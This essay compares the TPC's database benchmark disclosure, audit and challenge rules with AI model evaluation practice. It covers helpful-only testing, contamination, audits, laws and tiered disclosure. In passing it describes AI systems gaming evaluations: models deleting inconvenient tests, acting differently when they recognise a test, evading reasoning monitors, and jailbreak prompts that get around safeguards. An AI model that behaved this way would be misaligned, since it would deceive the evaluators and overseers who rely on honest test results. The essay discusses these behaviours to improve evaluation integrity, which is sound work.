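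That may well have been true, and OpenAI disclosed enough for readers to question it. The TPC's two-percent rule for changes after a test is stricter. An AI company could come close to that standard by running a sample of the dangerous-capability tasks on both versions and publishing the difference, with a threshold wide enough to allow for random variation.

Some safety tests should use a version of the model that isn't available to the public. For example, a company may want to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The released model refuses most of the questions, so the company can measure the model's underlying ability by testing a version without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model. In a hypothetical test of 100 virology questions, the helpful-only model might answer 60 correctly. The released model might answer 8 correctly, or 45 when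 an attacker uses a prompt that gets around its safeguards.

All three figures are useful. The 60 shows roughly what could become available if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards, or if the safeguards failed completely. The 8 reflects an ordinary user's experience, and the 45 shows how much protection the safeguards give against this attack. If the company publishes only the 8, readers may conclude that the model has little knowledge of virology, but they can't tell from the 60 alone whether the product is safe to release.

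The incentives also differ from those in a TPC test. A database vendor wants a high score, so the TPC's rules guard against inflated results. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is usually better for the company because it makes the model easier to release. The equivalent of a benchmark special would be a version that scores low in the test and is more capable in use. A helpful-only model hardly fits that description, because it makes the result look worse.

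A company that tests an unreleased version should therefore disclose how it differs from the released one and which safeguards were active. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for both in their reporting standard. The company should also give the released version's result on the same questions, and explain how it removed the refusals and whether this made the model worse at other tasks, since results from a damaged model could understate the danger. The released version matters most for propensity evaluations. Refusal training can change how a model behaves, so the rate at which a helpful-only model deletes inconvenient tests doesn't show how often customers will see the released model do it.

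### The election test

It can be unclear which system people use even when all the systems tested are on the market. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

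Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Programmers use this interface to send text to the model from their own software, and it is largely up to them to supply instructions and switch on tools such as web search. In the Claude app, Anthropic does this. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web. Microsoft didn't dispute which system was tested and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

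A similar argument arose in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described testing AI models' answers to election questions through developer interfaces. Meta called the analysis "meaningless", saying Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use to ask about elections. Proof News acknowledged that the chatbots might answer differently, but argued that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may well be using the models without knowing it.

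Under the TPC's definition, the system under test depends on what the score describes. A headline about "Claude" makes most readers think of the app. For that claim, the system under test is the app with its instructions, search and safeguards, and Anthropic's objection is reasonable. For a claim about software that other companies build on Claude, the developer interface is the right place to test, but the testers have to say which instructions and tools they used, because each company will choose its own.

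The objection also shouldn't end the matter. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists when, where and how to vote among the questions people bring to Claude, and the company wants the answers to be accurate. If the web results were comparable, the safeguards made little difference and the objection fails. But "comparable" could mean several things. For example, the average error rate for all seven chatbots might have been similar on the web while Claude's own was much lower. The nonprofit could settle this by publishing Claude's answers to each question on both interfaces, with the dates and whether web search was on. Anthropic could help by listing which election safeguards apply to each interface.

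### Why a later rerun may be impossible

Systems with TPC results also go off the market, but a determined rival may find old servers second-hand. When the developer of a closed model retires a snapshot, outsiders can only test its successor, which is a different product.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. In principle, Anthropic or an auditor with its permission could therefore rerun an evaluation on a retired model. Customers would still have no access to the model, and a faithful rerun would also need the old serving software and settings.

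Leaderboards also retire models. Arena had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues studied, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Singh and colleagues argue that this can make the remaining ratings less reliable, because those ratings depend partly on contests with retired models that newer entrants never face. Arena promised to mark retired models more clearly, and its 2026 policy includes a public list of them.

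Even a snapshot that is still on sale may not behave as it did on the day of the test. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three faults in its serving systems that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, though the model's name stayed the same. An evaluator who ran a benchmark that day could have published an unusually low score, and anyone who repeated the test a month later would not have known why theirs was higher. This variation adds to the small differences that batching causes. A dated public log of changes to the service would at least let evaluators check whether anything had changed during their test.

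Unreleased models are the worst case. Outsiders couldn't rerun the December 2024 test of o3 even on the day ARC Prize published it.

Open weights solve most of these problems. Anyone can download the files, record their checksums and, with the necessary hardware, run the same model years later. If they use a hosting company instead, they again depend on its settings, as in Epoch AI's comparison of providers. Open weights also make substitutions easier to catch. People noticed the Llama 4 variant because they could compare Arena's version with the one they had downloaded. If Meta had offered Llama 4 only as an online service, people could much more easily have attributed the difference to a system prompt. The variant's rating still can't be reproduced, because the weights Meta released were for the other version.

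### Models that recognise a test

A model can pass every check so far and still act differently in a test than in use if it recognises that somebody is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. The signs might be an invented company name, a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a question that resembles a known benchmark. A model that recognises a test of whether it would delete an inconvenient check might leave the check in place because it expects somebody to look.

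Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 for the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way and declined to give a formal assessment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

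If a model can spot tests, its good results may not carry over to real use, as with a benchmark special. But the TPC's test depends on an implementation's primary purpose, and here there may be none. Oracle's engineers wrote discrete transactions deliberately, whereas a model can learn to spot tests from published examples in its training data, or from training tasks that resemble evaluations, without anyone at the company intending it. The company can still truthfully confirm that it tested the version it sells, and the checksums will match.

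A rule for AI would therefore have to be based on effect rather than intent. Evaluators can remove the signs of a test, for instance by building scenarios from real customer tasks, and see whether the model behaves worse. They can also suppress the model's internal patterns linked to recognising tests. Anthropic did this for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025) and found that misbehaviour increased in some cases. This method requires access to the weights, so for closed models only the developer or an evaluator it trusts can use it.

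Neither method is conclusive. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that does mention it may behave the same way when it suspects nothing. Suppressing internal patterns can also disturb the model's other behaviour. But a developer that reports good behaviour could reasonably also publish figures on how often the model mentioned being tested, how it behaved in the runs where it didn't, and how much its behaviour changed when evaluators made the test harder to recognise.

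## Audit, challenge and penalties

Companies write their own disclosure reports, which may be unreliable, so the TPC has other people check them. A reviewer certifies each result before publication, competitors can challenge it afterwards, and the TPC can punish companies that misuse results in their advertising. AI companies increasingly let outsiders test their models, but most of this testing is voluntary, and there is no established procedure for contesting a score.

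### Certifying a TPCx-IoT result

The sponsor of a TPCx-IoT result needs approval from a certified auditor or a Pre-Publication Board, which consists of three members of the TPC committee responsible for the benchmark.

A sponsor that wants an auditor picks one from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. The auditor decides how thorough the audit has to be and whether to visit the test site. In a full audit, the auditor gets direct access to the sponsor's staff and equipment. If the sponsor has automated its tests and changed little since an earlier audit, the auditor may review only the changes. A score far above earlier ones is a reason to check more closely. The auditor then writes an attestation letter, which the sponsor has to include in its public report. The auditor doesn't have to publish any details of the audit.

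Under the TPC specification, an auditor is independent if the auditing agency has no financial stake in the outcome beyond its fee. The agency can't have sold performance consulting for the benchmark or have financial ties to the sponsor or any supplier of the tested system. The definition doesn't cover future work. A sponsor that finds one auditor too strict can hire another next time, so auditors who want repeat business have some reason to be lenient.

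The TPC tries to limit this by controlling who can be an auditor. Candidates normally take an open-book exam with at least 15 questions and need 85% to pass. They then apprentice with an existing auditor and are interviewed. The member companies vote on whether to accept them, and can later revoke an auditor's certification by a simple majority. So the vendors choose their auditors collectively, but no single vendor can appoint a friendly one.

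A Pre-Publication Board has the opposite bias, since its members may work for the sponsor's competitors. They serve for six months, must keep the result confidential until publication and may not exploit what they learn. The committee replaces any member who works for the sponsor. The board has ten business days, and the result counts as valid if nobody raises an issue in that time. If the board can't reach a decision, the case goes to the Steering Committee under the TPC policies, and the committee has five more business days to settle it.

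### What the auditor checks

The auditor or board confirms that the sponsor used the official kit, that both runs finished without errors, and that the report includes all the scripts and source code. Every system component must be commercially available and appear in the price list. The auditor or board also checks the workload size, the precision of the reported figures, the diagrams, the availability date and the prices.

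TPC auditors don't have to repeat the test. The TPC tells them to concentrate on the sponsor's method and makes the sponsor responsible for the truth of what it discloses. Auditors may test any of that information, but they aren't required to. The audit checklist also doesn't cover what the disclosure rules leave out, such as the number of configurations the sponsor tried.

The TPC states that an audit doesn't guarantee compliance. An audit only reduces the chance that somebody will find a violation later. TTA's report gives the same run two contradictory labels, which shows that fairly visible mistakes can get through certification.

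Auditors can also waive a requirement that would significantly burden the sponsor, but only with proof that the waiver doesn't affect any reported score. The sponsor must publish the waiver, the proof and a description of the burden. If the waiver allows a change to code in the official kit, the change must also fix a portability problem.

### Challenges from competitors

Once a TPCx-IoT result is public, TPC members have 60 days to challenge any part of it. For example, a rival database company that believes the sponsor left a software licence out of its price list would send a written challenge to the sponsor and to the chair of the Technical Advisory Board, which has seven representatives from member companies. The sponsor then has seven days to reply, unless the two companies agree on a longer period.

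If the reply satisfies the rival and the report needs no changes, the case ends. Otherwise the board votes on whether to take up the case, hears both companies and makes a recommendation. The TPC's Council, made up of its member companies, then decides.

The Council can declare the result non-compliant, which usually means that the TPC withdraws it. If the fault is minor, the Council can call it an "insignificant deviation", and the sponsor then has 30 days to publish a note that explains the fault and estimates its effect. A combined effect of more than 2% on performance or price-performance makes a result non-compliant. TTA's system cost $512,156, so a missing licence worth more than about $10,000 would exceed the limit. Some violations, such as a system that doesn't work correctly, make a result non-compliant whatever their effect on the score.

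A sponsor can't avoid a ruling by quickly withdrawing the result, because the review continues. But several rules favour sponsors. Only members can file challenges. If the Council hasn't voted by its second general meeting after a challenge, the result stands. And once the TPC has accepted a result, it reopens the case only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability. The TPC says results soon lose commercial relevance, so it would rather spend its limited resources on current ones.

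The advisory board's conflict-of-interest rule is also weak, because members can vote on a challenge even if their own company filed it or is its target. The board has seven members and decides by simple majority, so one such vote can decide the outcome. The Council has the final say, but outsiders can't judge how well this check works, because the TPC keeps its meetings confidential and leaves these cases out of its published highlights.

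### Fair use and the fine on Oracle

A company can mislead people by misquoting a valid result. The TPC's fair-use rules therefore require any claim based on a result to be true and verifiable from public information by someone who knows the subject but isn't an expert. The claim must include a date and a link to the result. Companies can't advertise estimates of future results, because nobody can verify them.

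Oracle broke this rule in 2009. From 27 August it ran advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* with the slogan "Sun + Oracle is Faster", comparing an unspecified system with IBM's published TPC-C result. Oracle said it would announce its own result on 14 October. On 29 September the TPC announced in *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) that it had fined Oracle and ordered it to stop running the advertisements. Oracle had no published result for the new system, which was enough to break the rule whether or not the system was faster.

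Oracle's fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). That is about 2% of the price of the system TTA tested, and surely far less than the advertisements cost. Fines were also rare. Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009) quotes a report that the previous fine was $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005.

Under the TPC's current policies, the fine for a major violation is $500 to $2,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the member has had a major fair-use violation in the previous four years. The TPC can also expel members, according to its quick guide to fair use (TPC, 2019). For a company of Oracle's size, the public reprimand was probably the more serious penalty, because IBM's sales staff could show it to customers.

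Oracle continued to compare itself with IBM after the reprimand. A later full-page advertisement claimed that Oracle's Exadata machines were 20 times faster, and IBM complained to the advertising industry's self-regulator. BBB National Programs' *NARB Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims* (2013) reports that Oracle discontinued the claims and that a review panel agreed this was the right step.

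The TPC also objects when companies alter a benchmark and keep its name. In June 2020 Nvidia announced that its graphics processors had run TPCx-BB, a data-analysis benchmark, up to 37 times faster than the record holder. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that Nvidia had rewritten the queries in Python and, as far as the TPC could tell, timed only one of the benchmark's three parts, leaving out loading the data and running many queries at once.

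The TPC took seven months after the announcement to declare Nvidia's comparisons invalid. Nvidia replied that it had to change the code to run it on graphics processors, that the improvement was real and that it was working on an official submission. Chris Elford, who chaired the benchmark's committee and worked at Nvidia's competitor Intel, thought the test would have been fine if Nvidia had explained the differences. Current TPC policies require companies to label such a test "Derived from" the benchmark and to state that its results aren't comparable with official ones.

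An AI developer does something similar when it runs SWE-bench Pro in its own harness and compares the score with the standard leaderboard. No organisation can make the developer add such a label.

### Databricks and Snowflake

In November 2021 Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, a TPC benchmark for data warehouses, which are databases built for analysis. Databricks (2021) published a full disclosure report on its own system, with an auditor's attestation letter. In the same announcement, it cited a test outside the audited result, in which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center found Databricks faster and cheaper than its competitor Snowflake.

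Ten days later, Snowflake's *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021) called the comparison a marketing stunt. Snowflake had run the 99 queries itself in 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had reported for Snowflake. It put the cost of its run at $267. Databricks had reported $1,791 for Snowflake and $275 for its own system. Snowflake's figure was lower than $1,791 partly because its run was faster and partly because it used the price of its Standard Edition, arguing that the test didn't need the more expensive Enterprise Edition.

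Snowflake's test wasn't an official result either. Snowflake measured only the single run of 99 queries, used data it had already loaded, and counted the faster of two runs, whereas TPCx-IoT counts the slower one. The official TPC-DS score also depends on loading time and how well the system handles many users. Snowflake did state that its figures weren't comparable with published TPC results, and it gave customers a script to repeat the test in about an hour. Databricks stood by its results in a reply quoted in Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake*.

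The TPC has a procedure that fits this dispute well. Under its current rules for enterprise benchmarks, which include TPC-DS, if a company wants to publish an official result for another vendor's product without permission, the TPC holds the result for a 60-day internal review. Members can then object that the tester didn't make a good-faith effort to get the best result. Snowflake could have raised the prices and query times in such a review. But companies can avoid the review by not submitting the competitor's result, and they usually have little reason to submit it.

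AI developers routinely publish tables that compare their new model with competitors' models. A rule like the TPC's would give a competitor time to point out an unsuitable harness or a low token budget before the table appeared. Sixty days would be far too long, because a new model can come out in that time, but even one week might be enough to catch the worst mistakes.

### Licences that restrict benchmarks

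Some vendors avoid such disputes with a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results. The clause is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Vendors argue that benchmarking is difficult and that other people's mistakes could mislead customers. Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021) accepts that people will get benchmarks wrong, but calls the rest of the argument bad faith and the clauses anti-competitive. Flink's makers were able to correct Databricks' 2017 test of Flink because it was published, which supports the blog's view.

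One good effect of the 2021 dispute was that Databricks and Snowflake both relaxed their terms. Databricks began to allow competitors to publish benchmarks with clear disclosures. Under its new policy, Snowflake asked that tests be fair, transparent and replicable. Both companies excluded features still in preview.

Permission to publish benchmark results is of little use without access to the product. *Benchmarks and Obscurantism* (2026), by melvyn, a product manager at the database company ClickHouse, describes a Databricks keynote in June 2026 in which a chart showed ClickHouse "crashing" at 1,200 to 1,500 queries per second. According to melvyn, Databricks didn't disclose the hardware, settings or cost. The Databricks product in the comparison was available only on request, and melvyn's request was still awaiting approval when the post came out.

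melvyn tested only ClickHouse. One server handled 420 queries per second with acceptable delays, and under heavier load it rejected queries but didn't crash. The test needed 30 to 40 servers to reach 15,000 queries per second. From these results, melvyn infers that Databricks used three ClickHouse servers. The inference is plausible, but it assumes similar hardware and settings, and those details were missing.

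Outsiders regularly publish scores for the main commercial AI models, so no general ban on benchmarks is in force there. Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which both sell access to frontier models, have had terms that come close to a disclosure rule. Customers may publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat them and let the cloud company benchmark their own products in return. AI developers more often restrict what people do with a model. Many forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and an evaluator who tests them without permission could lose access. The developer also decides who can test a model before release, much as Databricks decided who could try its new product.

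### MLPerf's peer review

MLCommons handles challenges to MLPerf results before publishing them. Companies submit their results, code and logs by a common deadline, then have several weeks to examine each other's submissions in private. A company that suspects a violation files an objection, the submitter answers, and a committee of participants rules on the objection. Submitters can correct some mistakes or withdraw their results. MLCommons then publishes the remaining results on the same day.

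TPC sponsors can advertise a result while it is still under review, whereas MLPerf reviewers should find most errors before any customer sees the score. The MLPerf reviewers are competitors who have just run the same benchmark, so they know which shortcuts are tempting. But they all benefit if the benchmark makes the industry look good, and outsiders take no part in the review.

MLPerf Inference, which measures how quickly a system runs a trained model, adds compliance tests to detect cheating. In one test, the software saves a sample of answers during the timed run and compares them with the answers from a separate accuracy run. This can expose a system that gives worse answers when it is timed. Another test sends the same query repeatedly. If the system answers much faster than it does with varied queries, it may be returning stored answers instead of computing them.

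AI evaluators face a similar problem with models that have memorised a benchmark. As a similar check, they could write new versions of some tasks and see whether the score drops.

### Outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators of AI models mostly run their own tests, whereas a TPC auditor checks a measurement that the sponsor has made. SecureBio, for example, tests whether models could help people misuse biology. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, and helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard. In 2026 SecureBio published a description of how it follows the standard.

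SecureBio asks developers for a snapshot as close as possible to the version they will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters. It discloses the configurations it tested, the agent harness, the tools and the dates of access. If the access wasn't good enough to support a conclusion, it commits to saying so.

SecureBio's rules go beyond the standard in several ways. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on tasks it has shared, which can reveal memorisation. It bars developers from training on its tests, and it gives them only summary statistics so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. The table compares its rules with those for TPC auditors and MLPerf reviewers.

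| | TPC auditor | MLPerf reviewers | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial interest beyond the fee, no ties to the sponsor or suppliers | Competitors of the submitter | No funding that depends on the results, no control by developers, public disclosure of conflicts |
| Access | Staff and equipment in a full audit | Submitted code and logs | Whatever the developer grants, which SecureBio discloses |
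| Payment | Sponsor pays | Reviewers' own employers pay | Some companies cover the costs; SecureBio does other assessments without their funding |
| Right to publish | A letter in the sponsor's report | MLCommons publishes the results and code | Its own report, after the developer has checked it for confidential information |

SecureBio is freer to publish its findings than a TPC auditor. If a database fails its audit, the sponsor can choose not to publish the result, and the auditor cannot discuss it without the sponsor's consent. The TPC encourages sponsors to give that consent but does not require it. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement when it considers disclosure appropriate. Developers can have business secrets removed but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details. It states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

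TPC auditors have more access and enforcement power than SecureBio. A sponsor that refuses to show an auditor its equipment won't get an official result, while an AI developer can turn SecureBio away and still release the model. SecureBio's principles are also promises about its own conduct. It will keep a dated record of changes to them, which helps, but it doesn't describe any outside body that checks whether it follows them.

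Developers tend to treat outside testing as optional. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims or add expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically have access only to a model's public interface, and rarely to training data, code or documentation.

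The same article summarises a 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, by authors from 28 institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Apollo Research. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine a company's safety practices as well as its models. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from the lowest, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to the highest, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. TPC audits would be nearer the bottom, since they cover a single result and largely trust what the sponsor discloses.

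Audits would need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. A common fund would weaken auditors' incentive to please a particular customer, an incentive that remains under the TPC's system. But the money would still come from the companies, so it matters a great deal who runs the fund and whether a company can stop paying after a bad report.

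Central testing reduces the need for audits. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme in which developers submit models for testing on unseen data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that all models are tested on the same data and scored with the same metrics, and that the results are public. Developers therefore can't choose a harness that favours their model or report only their best run. The programme began with three tasks, so it can't yet replace the tests that companies run themselves.

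### What the law requires

Few laws detail how companies should run AI evaluations, though the EU comes closest. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do so. For each model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report describing how they ran and scored the evaluations and how they elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

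The Code therefore covers evaluation settings, and it goes further than any model report that Reed and colleagues examined. But the details go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so an outside researcher still can't repeat the test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to publish prompts, token budgets or harnesses. A company could comply by reporting that its model stayed below a threshold, without publishing enough for anyone to check the claim.

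New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers it covers. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have made developers keep records detailed enough for others to replicate their tests. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's and seem to have dropped this requirement.

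Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much these audits reveal about evaluations will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will look at evaluation settings only where the framework mentions them. A company with a vague framework would then have an easier audit than one that committed to specific token budgets and numbers of runs.

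### Auditing a result that won't repeat exactly

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluators can't test an AI system once and declare it verified, because its output varies and developers keep updating it. That is true of claims about how the system will behave, but an auditor can still verify what happened in a particular test. Most of this work doesn't require the model to give the same answer twice.

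Suppose a company reports that its agent solved 350 of 500 coding tasks, with one attempt per task and a limit of two million tokens per attempt. The auditor first checks that the logs contain exactly 500 attempts, with plausible times and no missing tasks. If the company used another provider's model, the auditor can also compare the logs with the provider's bill. The 500 attempts can't have used more than one billion tokens, so if the bill shows eight billion, the company may have run the benchmark many times and published the best score. It may also have been fixing bugs in its harness, so the auditor would need to ask. The TPC's checklist doesn't cover discarded runs, so an AI audit could be stricter here.

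Checking the configuration mostly means comparing files. The saved requests show the system prompt, the tools and usually the temperature that the harness sent, and the container settings show the memory limit. If the company disclosed a limit of two million tokens and one attempt used three million, the model's randomness can't explain the discrepancy.

**Grading** is also easy to check, because the auditor can grade the saved answers again. For coding tasks, the auditor runs the test programs on the saved code. If people or models graded the answers, the auditor can give a random sample to independent experts. Suppose the company graded 25 of the 500 answers wrongly. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only five were wrong, the chance would fall to 47%, but five errors could change the score by at most one point.

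The auditor should also consider which mistakes would benefit the company. AISI reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with what matters for the decision. In a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score benefits the company, the auditor should check failures especially closely to see whether the model couldn't do the task or whether it refused, ran out of tokens or lost its connection to a tool.

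**Model identity** is much harder to verify, and it is the part of the audit where access to the company's systems matters most. A request may name the right snapshot while the provider serves something else, as happened during Anthropic's routing fault in 2025. An auditor inside the company can compare the checksum of the weights on the test servers with that of the released model, and check the serving software too. An outsider can only send the same prompts to both versions many times and compare the patterns in the answers. This would probably expose a substitution as large as Meta's on Arena, but it could easily miss a small change in numerical precision.

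The auditor could also rerun some of the tasks, but this would catch only large discrepancies. With the unpredictable agent from the earlier examples, chance alone could make a rerun of 100 tasks differ from the original by up to about 11 points, at the usual 95% level, and a rerun of all 500 by about five. A rerun could therefore expose an invented score, but not one that the company had raised by two points. The auditor would be more likely to find that by checking the logs and the grading.

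Logs can be falsified too, and a company that controls its own test servers has the best opportunity to falsify them. To make this harder, the auditor could choose the random seeds, watch part of the test, or have the harness send a checksum of each log to an outside server as soon as an attempt ends. The company could still tamper with a log before the harness sends the checksum, but it couldn't rewrite the log undetected after seeing the final score.

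## The case for adoption, premise by premise

The case for bringing TPC-style disclosure to AI evaluation rests on four premises:

1. Undisclosed settings change AI scores enough to mislead readers.
2. Disclosure lets other people notice when this has happened.
3. Evaluators can publish the details without spoiling the test or helping anyone do harm.
4. Developers will comply, at a cost they can bear.

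If all four are true, AI evaluations should adopt such rules.

The first premise is well supported for capability tests, where a different harness or token budget can change a score by tens of points. There is much less evidence for safety tests, but if nobody knows which settings affect a safety result, that is a reason to record them.

### What disclosure can expose

There is good evidence for the second premise too. Ververica found the fault in Databricks' test of Flink by reading the published code, and Reed and colleagues could explain o3's apparent lack of progress on virology because OpenAI had stated which format it used. One objection is that disclosure doesn't make a test valid or a configuration fair. A company can truthfully report that it gave its own model ten attempts at each task and a competitor's model one.

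Readers of such a report can at least see that the comparison is unfair, and sometimes they can correct it. If the company also publishes the outcome of every attempt, they can recalculate its model's score with one attempt per task and compare the two models fairly.

Even a complete and accurate list of settings may not show that a vendor ran the wrong test. Gábor Szárnyas has worked since 2018 for the Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC), which runs TPC-style benchmarks for graph databases, which store connections such as who knows whom. He has also worked for a database vendor since 2023. Szárnyas (2026), in *Database benchmarks*, reports that some vendors come to an audit without having read the specification properly, and have sometimes failed to implement parts of the benchmark.

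The LDBC also has rules for what counts as a valid run. In its main transaction benchmark, at least 95% of the queries must start less than a second after their scheduled time. An overloaded system therefore can't pass by leaving queries in a queue, which is how Alice's 30-second wait disappeared from the payment test. If the LDBC only required vendors to disclose the schedule, readers would have to check for delayed queries themselves.

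So the second premise is true in a weaker form. Disclosure lets other people detect a misleading score if they have the expertise and a reason to look.

### Test questions in the training data

The TPC can publish its whole workload because a sponsor that has read every line of the TPCx-IoT kit still has to write billions of records to disk. But in a test of knowledge or problem-solving, someone who knows the answers has very little left to do. If an evaluator publishes the questions and answers, they can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, and the model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out.

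Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and a model can solve 60% of tasks of this kind. If 100 of the tasks were in its training data and it gets them all right, it will score about 68%. A disclosure report would still show a normal harness, token budget and temperature.

Databases have a milder version of this problem. To answer a query, a database first chooses a plan, which is the order in which it searches and combines the tables. A vendor could store a perfect plan for each published query and have the database use it whenever that query arrives. Szárnyas shows a countermeasure in which the tester replaces the table and column names with gibberish. This prevents the database from matching the query to a stored plan and doesn't affect ordinary databases.

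This works less well on language models. A model that has memorised the fix for a well-known bug may recognise the bug even after someone renames the variables. A more thorough rewrite could change how hard the task is, and the evaluator then wouldn't know whether a lower score came from the disguise or from the change in difficulty.

The usual remedy is a held-out test set of tasks that the evaluator never publishes, like SecureBio's private ones. The model in the example should score about eight points lower on equally difficult private tasks. With 500 private tasks, that difference would exceed the 95% margin of error of about six points. With only 100, the margin would be about ten points, so the difference could be due to chance. An evaluator may therefore have to write almost as many private tasks as public ones.

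Private tasks also don't stay private for long. Whenever an evaluator tests a hosted model, the developer's servers receive the questions. A developer can promise not to train on them, but an outsider can't easily check that it complies.

### Dangerous details and the three tiers

Publishing some details could help an attacker. A report on a biological test might reveal which failed experiments a model can help fix, or how the testers got it to answer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes sorting the details into three groups according to who may see them.

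| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, field of biology, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and enhancements to the model, such as its harness or extra training |
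| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, training data and private test sets |

In the virology test example, the public would learn that the company asked questions about failed experiments. They would also see one question, with the name of the virus removed if necessary, and the model's accuracy next to that of human experts. Only the trusted network would learn exactly what kind of attack the company had in mind. If the testers found a prompt that made the model produce dangerous instructions, they would tell only the people who could act on the finding. The Forum suggests sharing it more widely after the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months.

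The tiers would keep the harness out of public reports, although it is the setting with the largest measured effect on agents' scores. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish such enhancements, but says there wasn't enough consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing either general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours staff spent improving the model's performance. Neither gives readers enough information to repeat a test or compare two results.

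It would be better to divide this category. A harness that lets a model read files, run code and search the web gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already download, but a training recipe that removes a model's refusals might be useful to them. Evaluators could publish the harness and withhold the recipe.

The tier can depend on the result, which is a harder problem. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. There are good reasons for this, but the company then decides how much to reveal after seeing the result. The company could call a result hazardous when it is mainly embarrassing. A TPC sponsor can choose not to publish a result, but if it publishes, it can't choose which parts of the report to leave out.

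Some of the experts wanted more transparency when a company claims that its model *can't* do something. This makes sense because an account of a failed attempt is less useful to attackers. Outsiders also need the details to judge whether the company tried hard enough, since a low token budget or an unsuitable harness can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### What to publish and what to seal

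Most settings reveal nothing about the questions. Knowing that an agent had two million tokens and 8 GB of memory doesn't help a reader find the answers or build a weapon. The table separates these harmless details from the ones that need protection.

| Detail | Risk of publishing it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, provider, sampling settings, budget, attempts, memory, cost | Almost none | Publish |
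| Ordinary harness and instructions | May reveal a company's product code | Publish, or give the exact version and add a score from a public harness |
| Questions in a public benchmark | None beyond the existing exposure | Give the version and a checksum |
| Private questions and answers | Spoils the test | Seal; publish the number, the topics and a retired example |
| Records of each attempt | They usually contain the questions | Publish for harmless public benchmarks, otherwise seal |
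| Methods for removing refusals | Could help attackers | Seal; publish the type of method and the effort spent |
| An attack that works on a model in use | Could help attackers immediately | Tell the developer and, where appropriate, the government until there is a fix |

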